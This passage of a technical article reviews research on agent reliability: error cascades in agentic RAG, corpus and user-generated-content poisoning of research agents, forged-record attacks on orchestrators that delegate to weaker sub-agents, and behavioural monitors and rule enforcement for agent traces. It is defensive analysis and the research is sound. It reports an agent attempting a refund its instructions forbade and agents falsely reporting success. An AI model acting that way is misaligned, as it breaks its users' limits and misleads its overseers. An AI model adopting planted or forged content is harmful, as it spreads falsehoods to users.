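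These were forced choices without step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers did not test dates. Models do make some use of provenance, then, but relevance and repetition can outweigh it, and neither experiment supports the assumption that a model will choose the more recent of two delivery notes. If the collection stores each note's date as a separate field, a program can do that comparison more reliably. (Even then, somebody may have scanned the old note again yesterday.)

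### How one wrong passage leads to others

A system that retrieves only once can return two conflicting documents together. But in agentic RAG, whatever the first search adds to the agent's working memory can affect what the agent searches for next.

Suppose the first search returns the old note, and the agent then searches for "confirmation that 50 units were delivered for invoice 4417". The vector search may return a stock forecast based on the old note and an email that quotes it, while the corrected note ranks lower because it contains a different number. The agent would then have three passages that agree, but it would have found two of them by searching for the figure in the first.

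Suppose, for illustration, that a single search returns the wrong figure 10% of the time. Three independent searches would all return it 0.1% of the time. But if a wrong first result raises the chance of error in each later search to 80%, all three are wrong $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 6.4\%$ of the time. An agent that treats the three results as independent would underestimate this probability by a factor of 64.

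Repeated retrieval can also correct an early error, which is one of the main reasons for using it. Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, notes that IRCoT, a method that alternates between reasoning and searching, reduced factual errors in the reasoning by up to 50%. Whether retrieval corrects an error probably depends largely on how the agent words its query. "How many units did we receive for invoice 4417?" can retrieve either figure, whereas a query that already includes the figure 50 favours passages that contain it.

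### CHARM: a detector for cascades

Mishra calls an error that grows in this way a cascading hallucination and proposes a detector for it, CHARM (Cascading Hallucination Aware Resolution and Mitigation). CHARM assumes a pipeline of five stages: forming the query, retrieving documents, reasoning, using tools and writing the answer. A cascade occurs when one stage produces a factual error, the next stage receives it as valid context and produces output that is consistent with the error but false, and the error does not shrink.

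Checks on single steps miss such cases because they ask whether an output follows from its input, and in a cascade it does.

Mishra distinguishes four types of cascade and produced each artificially.

| Cascade | How the error enters | How Mishra produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The first search returns a false document | Replaced the top document with a false version |
| Inference | The agent draws a wrong conclusion from correct evidence | Added a misleading cue to the context at the second stage |
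| Context poisoning | Manipulated outside data enters the agent's memory | Inserted false passages into the collection |
| Confidence inflation | A later stage treats a tentative claim as certain | Removed words such as "possibly" |

The detector runs alongside the pipeline and has four parts:

1. A fact verifier compares each stage's output with the evidence retrieved at the start. It uses a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another, and the support score must reach 0.72. As a precaution against a false top document, it also compares the output with a summary of the top three.
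2. A consistency tracker converts each output into a vector and flags a change in meaning between stages that exceeds a threshold of 0.18.
3. A confidence monitor compares the model's confidence at each stage, $p_i$, with a running expectation, $\mu_i = \alpha_i/(\alpha_i+\beta_i)$, and flags an excess of more than 0.15. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ start at 2. After each stage, the monitor adds $p_i$ to $\alpha$ and $1-p_i$ to $\beta$.
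4. A trigger combines the three anomaly scores, each between 0 and 1, and halts the run if

$$0.4\,a_{\text{fact}} + 0.4\,a_{\text{consistency}} + 0.2\,a_{\text{confidence}} \geq 0.55.$$

No single part can halt a run under this formula, since the largest weight is 0.4. Under the confidence rule, the expected confidence starts at 0.5 and rises slowly, so even a model with a steady confidence of 0.9 exceeds it by more than 0.15 at all five stages. This is hard to reconcile with the 3.9% false-alarm rate that Mishra gives for this part alone.

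The tests used GPT-4o and 1,500 runs with injected errors. Retrieval cascades came from HotpotQA (500 runs), inference cascades from MuSiQue (400) and context poisoning from 2WikiMultiHopQA (400). All three are public collections of questions that require facts from several documents. A custom set of 200 runs contained 50 cascades of each type. Mishra measured false alarms on separate runs without injected errors. Mishra reports 500 of these runs, but the counts listed for the four sets add up to 600.

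CHARM detected 89.4% of the injected cascades within one stage of injection, with a false-alarm rate of 5.3%. Its detection rate ranged from 86.1% on MuSiQue to 92.5% on HotpotQA. RAGAS, which checks retrieved documents, detected 41.7%. SelfCheckGPT, which checks only the final answer, detected 24.3%, and the agent detected 12.8% when asked to review its own answer.

The usefulness of these rates would depend on how common cascades are. If 20 runs in 1,000 contained a cascade, CHARM would detect about 18 of them and raise about 52 false alarms, so roughly three alarms in four would be false.

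### What injected errors leave untested

Researchers can score early detection of an injected error because they know where it starts. But errors made for a test may be easier to detect than real ones. Mishra acknowledges that the synthetic errors were designed to be distinguishable in meaning. When each run in the custom set also included three false documents that closely resembled the correct one, detection fell from 91.2% to 84.1% and false alarms rose to 7.8%.

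Mishra also ran CHARM on 50 HotpotQA runs that had failed without injected errors. It flagged 38, and manual inspection found cascade-like errors in 34 of these. The 12 it missed had gone wrong only at the final stage. Because all 50 runs were known failures, this small test cannot show how often CHARM would raise false alarms in natural use. In the main test, the runs without injected errors had all ended in correct answers, so it left out intermediate cases, such as a run that reaches the right answer after an early error.

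A genuine but outdated document is a harder case than most of the injected ones. Nothing in the invoice run contradicted the figure of 50, so the fact verifier and the consistency tracker would have little to flag. CHARM might detect the problem if the corrected note were among the top three results. If the search returned only the old note and texts based on it, the summary of the top three would repeat the error.

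### Planted documents and false memories

Attackers may also plant documents in the collection, which *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, calls corpus poisoning. Some planted documents contain false claims, while others contain instructions that the model may mistake for the user's. In tests on small models and small document collections, *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a single planted document claiming that experts had revised an accepted fact often changed the model's answer.

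An agent's long-term memory can have the same problem. Mishra and colleagues describe a common design that stores past experiences as vectors and retrieves relevant ones later, which amounts to RAG over the agent's own history. An outsider can try to insert a false entry, but the agent can also create one by mistake. If the payer stores "the full order for invoice 4417 arrived" based on the old note, a later search may return both, and they would look like separate pieces of evidence.

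For agents that search the open web, the collection includes pages that almost anyone can edit. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many searches and write a report with citations. One might expect many searches to reach many different sources. The researchers tested this with 176 questions in 11 topic clusters, such as cancelling a service or choosing antivirus software. For a page $u$ and a set of related questions $Q$, they defined recurrence as

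$$\rho(u;Q) = \frac{\text{number of questions in } Q \text{ for which the agent retrieved } u}{|Q|}.$$

In three open-source systems, user-generated pages such as Reddit threads made up 17–23% of the retrieved URLs. In at least 10 of the 11 question clusters, the same user-generated page appeared for more than one question, and one system retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions in a cluster.

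The researchers then tested the effect of adding false text to a recurring page. To keep the false text off the live web, they intercepted the search results on their own machines and added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. The probability that the final report mentions the invention, $P(M)$, is the probability that the agent receives the altered text, $P(E)$, multiplied by the probability that the report mentions the invention if the agent has received that text, $P(M \mid E)$. The table gives the results for one altered page per topic.

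| System | Received the text | Mentioned it after receiving it | Mentioned it overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

Of the three systems, OmniThink was the most resistant to the false text, apparently because it passes on only the three chunks of text most similar to each part of the report. In Co-STORM, a claim that one agent cites in a single turn enters a shared store and stays available for the final report. When full Reddit threads replaced short search snippets, the false text made up only 0.5–3.9% of the retrieved text, but 30–53% of the reports that received it still mentioned the invented subject. The share also varied by subject, from at most 30% in any of the three systems for an invented cryptocurrency to 45–100% for an invented roadside assistance service.

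Zhang and colleagues counted citations in commercial products rather than attacking them, because an attack would have required publishing falsehoods on the live web. User-generated pages received 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research but 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research. These counts do not measure how often a false addition to such a page would reach a product's reports. Some evidence of real attempts comes from moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements, who reported being targeted. In a simulation of that case with 460 questions, the agent's report mentioned a nonexistent compound 10% of the time.

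A common filter that rejects text a language model finds improbable did not work, because the planted snippets were more fluent than ordinary posts and the filter would have discarded the ordinary posts instead. Comparing whole reports also failed, because a report with a planted claim resembled its clean version more closely than two clean reports on the same topic resembled each other. Blocking eight sites that host user-generated content prevents attacks through those sites, and it lowered the average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues argue, plausibly, that this score does not capture the loss of first-hand advice, but they did not measure that loss directly.

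### When comparing sources works

Comparing sources can reveal that two delivery notes disagree, that a leaflet gives an implausible dose or that an answer does not match its citation. The comparison works only if the search returns a source that disagrees with the false one and the system then reports the conflict or has a good way to resolve it.

How strongly agreement among documents supports a claim depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose the true figure is either 40 or 50, both equally likely beforehand, and each document gives the right one nine times in ten. If one document lists 50, the odds in favour of 50 are nine to one. If $n$ documents list 50 and their errors are independent, the odds are $9^n$ to one, or 729 to one for three documents. If the other documents copied the first, the odds remain nine to one, however many copies there are.

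A retrieval system usually cannot distinguish these cases. A program can remove exact duplicates, but an email that paraphrases the old note will pass as a new source. Schuster and colleagues found that even an exact copy can sway a model, so the system tends to treat repetition as corroboration. Recording where each figure came from would help, provided that summaries preserve the record. An orchestrator that receives only a sub-agent's summary may be unable to trace three citations back to one forum post, or to a forged record.

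Documents in different file formats and from different departments may not be independent either. The warehouse table is useful evidence against the old note because staff counted the boxes. If they had copied the quantity from the delivery note, the table would also have contained 50, and comparing the two would have appeared to confirm the wrong number.

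## Modelling an agent's normal behaviour

When every record an agent can find repeats the same wrong number, comparing the records won't expose the error, but the agent's steps may still look unusual. Suppose the developer gives the payer a second tool, which reads the warehouse table, and the payer almost always uses it before paying. If the payer then pays straight after reading the delivery note, that run stands out, whatever number the note contains.

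A behavioural model describes what an agent normally does in a given situation, and is usually learned from traces. In its simplest form it is a set of probabilities $p(a \mid z)$, where $z$ is the situation and $a$ the next action. This looks like the policy $\pi(a \mid M)$, but an observer estimates $p$ from outside the agent and has to decide which details of the agent's memory belong in $z$.

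Developers use descriptions of an agent's normal behaviour in three ways. They can run the agent several times on one task and see whether it does the same thing each time. They can compare a new run with a baseline learned from past runs. Or they can write down the required order of steps themselves and check each run against it.

### Agreement across repeated runs

Because a model's output is partly random, an agent may take different steps when it receives the same request twice. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested whether such differences predict mistakes. The agent had three tools, for searching titles, fetching a text and submitting an answer. Four models each attempted 200 HotpotQA questions ten times, which makes 8,000 runs. The agreement score for a question $x$ is the share of the $k$ runs that gave the most common answer:

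$$s(x) = \frac{\max_a N_a(x)}{k}.$$

Here $N_a(x)$ is the number of runs that gave the answer $a$. If seven of ten runs answer "Oslo", the score is 0.7. The system answers if the score reaches a chosen threshold and otherwise abstains. The table shows the results with three runs per question.

| Model | One run correct | Majority of three correct | Correct when all three agree | Questions answered when all three must agree |
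|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Majority voting barely helped. According to Mehta, this is because an early wrong step commits a run to a wrong course, and separate runs often take the same wrong step. Abstaining helped three of the models considerably, though it left around 40% of the questions unanswered, but it did almost nothing for Gemini.

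The gain appears only over many questions. For any one question, three matching answers are weak evidence about what the agent would do in the long run. By Mehta's own bound, with 95% confidence, the observed score can differ from the true one by as much as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2k}},$$

which is 0.78 for three runs and still 0.30 for twenty.

Models were also more often correct when their steps varied less between runs. When a model used at most two different action sequences in ten runs, it was right 82–87% of the time, compared with 41–65% when it used four or more. Much of this gap comes from difficulty, since an agent is more likely both to vary its steps and to fail on a hard question. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama, and near zero for Claude. Using the best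 measure of agreement for each model to detect wrong answers gave an AUROC of 0.62 for Claude and 0.78 for Gemini.

Three runs of the payer could pay the invoice three times. This experiment did not have that problem, because Mehta's tools only read from a fixed collection and one run could not affect the next. A developer would have to repeat the payer's runs on a copy of the system, or stop each one just before the payment.

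### Comparing actions in like situations

Counting whole sequences is crude, because two runs count as different even if the only difference is that one looked up an extra date. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead merges the repeated runs of a task into one graph. Each node is a situation, which combines the current environment with what the agent has already learned, and each arrow is an action that leads from one situation to another. Runs that reach the same situation share a node, even if one gets there at step 3 and another at step 8.

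At a node $v$ that $n_v$ runs visit, the local score is the share of pairs of runs that took the same action:

$$S_v = \frac{1}{\binom{n_v}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}[a_i(v) = a_j(v)].$$

Here $a_i(v)$ is the action that run $i$ took at $v$, and the bracketed term is 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise. Suppose ten runs of the payer reach the point where it has read the note but not the table. Eight then query the table and two pay. There are 45 pairs of runs, of which 28 agree on querying and one agrees on paying, so $S_v = 29/45$, or about 0.64. A node that only one run visits scores zero. The score for the whole task is

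$$S_G = \frac{\sum_v n_v S_v}{\sum_i T_i},$$

where $T_i$ is the number of actions in run $i$. A situation that many runs share therefore counts for more, and a low $S_v$ shows the developer where the runs part.

Ma and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4-mini ten times on each task in three benchmarks. They used Spearman's correlation to compare the score with each task's success rate. This correlation is 1 when two measures put the tasks in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. To calculate the AUROC, they counted a task as successful if at least half of its runs succeeded.

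| Benchmark | Correlation with success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 0.80–0.83 | 0.91–0.96 |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 0.57–0.74 | 0.75–0.88 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.25–0.40 | 0.64–0.72 |

The association is weakest in WebShop, probably because nearly every run consists of searching, clicking on a product, choosing options and buying. An agent that buys the wrong shoes takes much the same steps as one that buys the right ones. Paying invoices is more like shopping in WebShop than like searching a house for a saltshaker.

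The AUROC averaged 0.811 over all nine combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 0.632 for Mehta's count of distinct sequences. Asking the agent how confident it was gave 0.769, better than every earlier measure of consistency that Ma and colleagues tested. In Mehta's own comparison on HotpotQA, stated confidence did about as well as chance (0.48–0.55). The two studies used different question wording, tasks and models, so neither result establishes whether stated confidence is useful in general.

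Part of GraphACM's success may come from the length of the runs. Failed ALFWorld tasks took 46–48 steps on average, near the limit of 50, while successful ones took 15–23. When a run returns to an earlier node, its extra actions increase the denominator of $S_G$ but not the numerator. Ten runs that repeated the same loop would therefore get a low score even if their actions were identical.

Two actions can count as the same if they use the same tool, or only if their arguments match too. The stricter rule raised the average AUROC from 0.794 to 0.811, but it made no improvement in AppWorld, where tool names already distinguish most operations. Arguments clearly matter for the payer, since paying invoice 4417 and paying invoice 4471 are calls to the same tool.

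### What a developer learns by comparing traces

To repair a system, a developer also needs to know why its runs diverge. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool that lines up runs by "information nodes", the points at which a system has obtained something it needs, such as a share price, however it did so. The tool converts the orchestrator's messages into vectors and proposes a boundary wherever one message differs sharply in meaning from the next. A language model describes each stretch between boundaries, and the developer corrects the resulting list.

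In the main example, a developer examined five runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system from Microsoft, on the task of rebalancing an investment portfolio. None of the runs finished, and they failed in different places. In some, the file agent could not find the right path. In others, the web agent kept returning to the same sites until a CAPTCHA blocked it, and the run continued without raising an error. The runs that got further had switched to writing a script to fetch the prices. The developer concluded that the orchestrator needed a signal for stalled browsing, so that it would switch methods sooner. A single failed trace would have shown the blocked searches, but not that another method was available and worked better.

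Five other specialists tried the tool on the same example and liked it. This is modest evidence, because the study collected their opinions and ratings of mental effort but did not test whether they were faster or more accurate than with ordinary logs. Yan and colleagues also expect difficulties with open-ended tasks, where runs may share few milestones.

### Surprise under a learned baseline

A learned baseline needs only one new run and a store of old ones. One simple baseline is a Markov chain, which assumes that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. If past runs were in state $i$ $c_i$ times and moved from it to state $j$ $c_{ij}$ times, the estimated probability of that move is $P_{ij} = c_{ij}/c_i$.

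Suppose the payer read a delivery note in 100 past runs, then checked the warehouse table in 95 of them and paid at once in the other 5. The surprise of a step is $-\log_2 P_{ij}$, in bits. Checking the table has a surprise of 0.07 bits, and paying at once has 4.3, slightly more than getting four heads in a row from a fair coin. The surprise of a run is the sum over its steps. If the payer pays after 80% of its checks, a run that reads, checks and pays has a surprise of 0.4 bits. Long runs accumulate surprise even when each step is ordinary, so a detector should use the average per step or the single most surprising step.

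A step that never occurred in the past would have a probability of zero and infinite surprise. The usual remedy, which *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies to agent traces, is to add one to every count:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{c_i + m + 2}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of intermediate states, and the 2 stands for the two possible endings, success and failure. With four intermediate states, paying at once now has a surprise of 4.1 bits, and a step never seen before has 6.7 bits.

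The assumption that the next step depends only on the current one is often false, and the paper tests it by checking whether a chain that also uses the previous step fits the traces better. Chains fitted to half of the traces from seven controlled frameworks predicted the share of runs in the other half that succeed within a given number of steps to within 5.3 percentage points. These traces are tidier than real ones, and the paper leaves tests on the τ-bench and SWE-bench runs to future work.

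A chain can fit the data well even if its states are poorly chosen. If one state is just "table read", then paying afterwards counts as normal whether the table contained 50 or 40. To separate the two cases, the developer has to split that state into "table read, order complete" and "table read, order short", which requires knowing beforehand which facts matter.

A chain can also predict whether a run will become unsafe. *ProbGuard* (2025) uses the current state to estimate the probability that the run will remain safe, and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold set by the user. It could stop the payer before the payment if similar runs had gone wrong often enough for the chain to have learned the risk.

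### Detection rates and false alarms

An alarm set at 4 bits would go off whenever the payer paid at once. If all five past runs in which the payer did this were harmless, for example because the invoices were tiny, the alarm would have a false-alarm rate of about 5% and no true detections.

Whether that is tolerable depends on how rare real faults are. Suppose that 1% of runs are faulty, and that the alarm catches 80% of these and goes off in 5% of the good runs. Of 10,000 runs, 100 are faulty and 80 of those trigger the alarm. So do 495 of the 9,900 good runs. The share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

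$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.80}{0.01 \times 0.80 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.14.$$

About six alarms in seven are therefore false. Catching every faulty run would raise the precision only to 17%, whereas reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to 62%. How much false alarms matter also depends on the response to them. If a program responds by querying the warehouse table, 495 unnecessary queries use almost no resources, but a person would have to read 575 traces to find 80 faults.

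Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, report similar numbers from an experiment. They built a baseline from successful τ-bench runs only, using the model's activations, the numbers that it computes internally before each action. The score of a step is its distance from the average successful step,

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \left\lVert \frac{h_t - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert_2,$$

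where $h_t$ holds the $d$ activations at step $t$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their mean and standard deviation in successful runs. A run gets the score of its most unusual step. On 660 runs, of which only 64 had succeeded, the AUROC was 0.787. Merely counting the steps gave 0.716, and a language model acting as judge gave 0.433, no better than guessing. In a smaller set without any tool errors, which comes closest to a truly silent failure, the AUROC for activations fell to 0.624. With the alarm set to flag 10% of good runs, its precision would be 25% if one run in 20 failed, and 6% if one in 100 did. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the score to decide which runs people should review first. It also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model generally lack.

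Some published detection rates are much higher. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, recorded traces from two multi-agent systems, a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant. A classifier trained on labelled examples was right 98% of the time on the first and 95% on the second, and one trained only on normal runs reached 96% and 90%. These results make the method look better than it is. The researchers generated the traces themselves, partly with deliberately poor instructions, so that well over half were anomalous. They also labelled a run anomalous if it used any agent or tool more than once, and the classifier received the numbers of steps and tools as inputs, so it could largely reconstruct the labelling rule. (The class counts for the stock-market set add up to 4,725, but the stated total is 4,275.) The classifiers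 tended to miss short runs that left the expected path without a loop or an error message, such as a run in which the payer skips the table.

Other detectors have been less thoroughly tested against ordinary behaviour than their headline scores suggest. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.88–0.94 on synthetic benchmarks and a detection time of 32 milliseconds. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged runs that are faulty, with the share of faulty runs caught, and it depends on how common faults are in the test. A detector that scores 94% on both when half the runs are faulty must flag 6% of the good ones. If only one run in 100 were faulty, its precision would be about 14%. *TrajAD* (2026) creates its anomalies by altering correct runs, because few datasets contrast normal runs with anomalous ones. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports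 that a classifier trained on 35,000 synthetic traces raised false alarms on 66.7% of harmless data.

Even a correctly identified anomaly does not always mean that the run failed. In *MAADBench* (2026), where groups of agents solve puzzles, between 7.7% and 30.4% of the anomalies were failed actions in puzzles that the agents later solved.

### Written rules of order

If the payer must always check the table before paying, a developer can simply write that down. Checking a run against formal rules while it is under way is called runtime verification. For the invoice system, a rule might be

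$$\text{pay}(i) \text{ at step } t \;\Rightarrow\; \text{some step } t' < t \text{ returned a count for } i \text{ of at least } q_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the number of units ordered. Unlike a check of one action against the user's intent, it concerns the whole sequence. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) argues that this is where the trouble usually lies, since a single tool call rarely breaks a rule by itself.

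*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) presents a system of this kind, Agent-C. A developer writes rules such as "identify the customer before opening an order", and Agent-C translates them into logical formulas. Whenever the model proposes a tool call, a solver checks whether the trace would still satisfy the formulas with that call added. If it would not, the model has to generate a different call. The rules can also refer to the system state. For example, one rule allows a refund only to the original payment method or a gift card, and Agent-C checks this against the order's record. Without that rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account even though its instructions forbade it.

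On τ-bench, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% and from 66.1% to 70.6% respectively. Compliance is 100% by design, because the system refuses every call that breaks a rule. However, the system enforces only the rules someone has written. The rule above, for example, would have stopped the original payment, but it would also accept a count from last month.

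### From consistent to correct

Agreement scores and learned baselines both depend on an inference from consistent behaviour to correct behaviour. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. The observed runs show what the agent normally does with tasks like this one.
2. There are few ways to do a task correctly and many ways to get it wrong, so mistakes scatter while correct runs resemble one another.
3. What the agent normally does is usually right.
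4. Nothing relevant has changed since those runs.
5. A run that resembles them is therefore probably correct, and one that departs from them is suspect.

The correlations in *GraphACM* are evidence that mistakes differ from one another, at least in ALFWorld and AppWorld. But agents also repeat mistakes. In Mehta's experiment, agents behaved consistently but answered wrongly on between 5.5% and 10% of the questions, and these cases made up 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors. Claude's majority answer was right on 83.5% of all questions and about 87% of those where it behaved consistently, a difference of less than four points. For Gemini, the figures were 72% and 85%. The more consistently an agent behaves overall, the weaker the evidence its consistency on a given question provides that the answer is right.

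In the original invoice run, the payer had no access to the table, so ten repetitions would probably have produced ten identical payments, all caused by the old note. Repeating a run averages out the randomness in the model's output but does not correct errors in its context.

A baseline can absorb mistakes in the same way. If the payer has always ignored a condition in the clerk's request, ignoring it counts as normal in the baseline. Building the baseline only from successful runs helps, but agents often report success falsely, so the developer needs an independent record of which runs succeeded. That record can contain some errors. Naagarajan and Streif's activation baseline remained useful when about 30% of the runs used to build it were undetected failures.

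Baselines also go out of date. A new version of the model may check the table twice or word its messages differently, and an unchanged detector will then flag good runs or miss bad ones, whereas a written rule about checking the table stays valid whichever model makes the payments. Naagarajan and Streif found that their baseline did not hold when the agent changed. The AUROC of a baseline built on the text of the conversations fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different model played the customer, even though the agent was the same. For many companies, the supplier decides when to update the model. Rebuilding the baseline may take little data, since the activation baseline was stable with as few as five successful runs, but somebody has to notice that it is needed.

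Sometimes the unusual response is the right one. The Magentic-One runs that made progress were those in which the system stopped browsing and wrote a script. On Mehta's hardest questions, 27 of the 69 cases with varied behaviour included at least one correct run. A system that suppressed variation might have lost those runs. The invoice system could have the same problem. If every order so far has arrived in full, the payer has always read the table and then paid. When the first short delivery comes, withholding payment gets the highest possible surprise because that step is absent from the baseline, while paying for the ten missing units would look normal.

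## How an error passes from one agent to another

The payer in the invoice run behaved as it always did and reasoned correctly from a false figure that the analyst had passed on. To measure how often errors spread this way, a researcher has to distinguish between an agent that has adopted a claim and one that has merely repeated it.

### Two tests for adoption

An agent adopts a false claim if its output passes either of two tests. The output passes the entailment test if it can be true only when the claim is true. For an order of 50 units, "The order is complete" entails that 50 units arrived, although it contains no number. The output passes the removal test if the agent's conclusion changes when the tester deletes the claim from the message and runs the agent again. For example, a tool call to pay invoice 4417 entails nothing about the delivery, but if the agent no longer makes the call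 once the figure of 50 is removed, the payment depended on that figure.

The entailment test requires reading for meaning. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, gave models false statements, such as that the capital of France is Lyon, and looked for them in the answers using a keyword search and a judge model. The keyword search also flagged answers that corrected the false statement, such as "not Lyon, but Paris". Measured against the judge model, it had a false-alarm rate of 83% on false facts.

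The removal test can miss adoption when a claim arrives twice. If two analysts both report 50, deleting one report changes nothing, even though the payer relies on the figure. The tester therefore has to delete both.

The acceptance probability is the probability that a receiver adopts a sender's message given that the message is wrong. It depends on the channel as well as the receiver, because the same model may accept a text through one channel and reject it through another.

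### Four outcomes of a handoff

Suppose the analyst wrongly reports that 50 units arrived, and the payer has access to the warehouse table. The handoff can then end in four ways.

| Outcome | What the payer does |
|---|---|
| Adoption | Has no figure of its own and pays because of the 50 |
| Correction | Checks the table, finds 40 and withholds the payment |
| Loss | Passes on a note about the invoice that omits the quantity |
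| Override | Has already read 40 in the table, but accepts 50 and pays |

The number of errors falls when a false claim is lost, even though no agent has found the truth. But losing a true claim, such as the date on the old delivery note, can make an agent more likely to adopt a false one later.

Override is a worse form of adoption, because the system gives up a right answer it already had. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) measured override in simulated conversations with 13 models. Each model read a short passage, answered a question about it, and then received a message arguing for the wrong answer. When Claude Haiku 4.5 no longer had the passage, it abandoned a correct answer on 133 of 180 questions if a peer contradicted it, and on 168 if the sender posed as an expert. When it still had the passage, it kept its answer on all 180, even against the strongest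 attack. So did every other model except GPT-3.5-turbo, which gave way on 90.

Not all of this switching is persuasion. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 105 correct answers after losing the passage, without receiving any contradictory message.

### A strong orchestrator and a weaker reader

Wang and Mannby's main experiment tested whether delegating to a cheaper model makes a system easier to mislead. It used two real products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which are coding agents that can start sub-agents.

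The researchers wrote 180 facts about invented people, so the agent could not have learned the answers in training. One passage states that Kessa Lorn designed the Velra compact and that Kessa Cole surveyed a ferry road. The agent had to search a store of files to find out which of the two designed the compact. The genuine record stayed in the store, but the researchers added forged documents that supported the wrong answer.

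Each forgery had two visible flaws. It carried an earlier date than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked the accession line, a catalogue entry that every genuine record had. The forgeries came in several kinds:

- A "correction" is a notice that someone has amended the record.
- A "gloss" is a note in which a senior archivist claims that people have misread the record.
- "Volume" means several later sources that repeat the false version.
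- "Stacked" combines all of these, as five documents in a store of 35 files.

An error counted only if the agent answered correctly without the forgery and gave the forged answer with it. In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Opus 5 and the weaker sub-agent was Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the orchestrator was GPT-5.6 Sol and the weaker sub-agent was GPT-5.6 Terra. Wang and Mannby also built a simple agent program of about 200 lines and could control every part of it. The table gives the number of errors out of 180, unless it states a different total. A dash means they did not report that arrangement.

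| System and forgery | Orchestrator reads alone | Weaker model reads alone | Orchestrator delegates to weaker model | Orchestrator delegates to equal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, gloss | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, stacked | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Claude Code, correction without flaws | 175 | – | 173 | – |
| Codex, gloss | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
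| Codex, volume | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Codex, stacked | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex, correction | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex, correction without flaws | 180 | – | 180 | – |
| Own program, stacked | 27 | – | 149 | – |
| Own program, volume | 0 of 540 | – | 553 of 900 | 11 of 540 |

With the stacked forgeries, Opus 5 made one error when it read the files itself, none when a second Opus 5 read them for it, and 75 when Haiku did.

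Delegation does this damage only when the weaker model would accept the forged correction and the stronger one would reject it. Codex accepted 172 of the 180 corrections when its orchestrator read them directly, so delegation could hardly raise the acceptance rate. Once Wang and Mannby removed both flaws from the correction, Opus 5 accepted it almost every time, with or without a sub-agent.

The paper's abstract reports "almost zero" errors in over 1,000 trials in which orchestrators read alone. The exact count is two in 1,080, but this excludes every arrangement in which the orchestrator often failed. Across all the direct readings in the table, orchestrators made 686 errors in 2,340 trials, or 331 in 1,980 without the flawless forgeries. Reading the records itself therefore does not generally protect a strong model from forgeries.

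The title overstates the result in another way. With the gloss, each system did almost as badly as its weaker member, but with the stacked forgeries, Claude Code made 75 errors while Haiku alone made 136, so the orchestrator evidently stopped some of Haiku's errors. The system also did not simply repeat Haiku's mistakes. Of its 20 errors with the gloss, 15 were on facts that Haiku had answered correctly on its own. Some of this is chance, since two measurements of the same fact disagreed 13% of the time.

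### What the controls rule out

Delegation by itself caused no errors in either product in 180 runs where the store contained no forgery. The strength of the sub-agent mattered much more. The researchers tested three orchestrators in eight pairings in their own program. The five pairings whose sub-agent was weaker than the orchestrator each made between 92 and 148 errors in 180 runs, while the three whose sub-agent was equally strong each made between one and six.

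The arrangements also differ in how the task is worded, and this difference is harder to dismiss. An orchestrator that reads the files itself has to choose between two named answers, but when it delegates the reading, it usually asks a sub-agent to summarise what the files say. Wang and Mannby describe a control that gives the sub-agent the original question word for word, but they report no result for it. The wording cannot explain everything, because equal sub-agents also worked from summaries of the task and made few errors, though it could still add to a weak model's errors.

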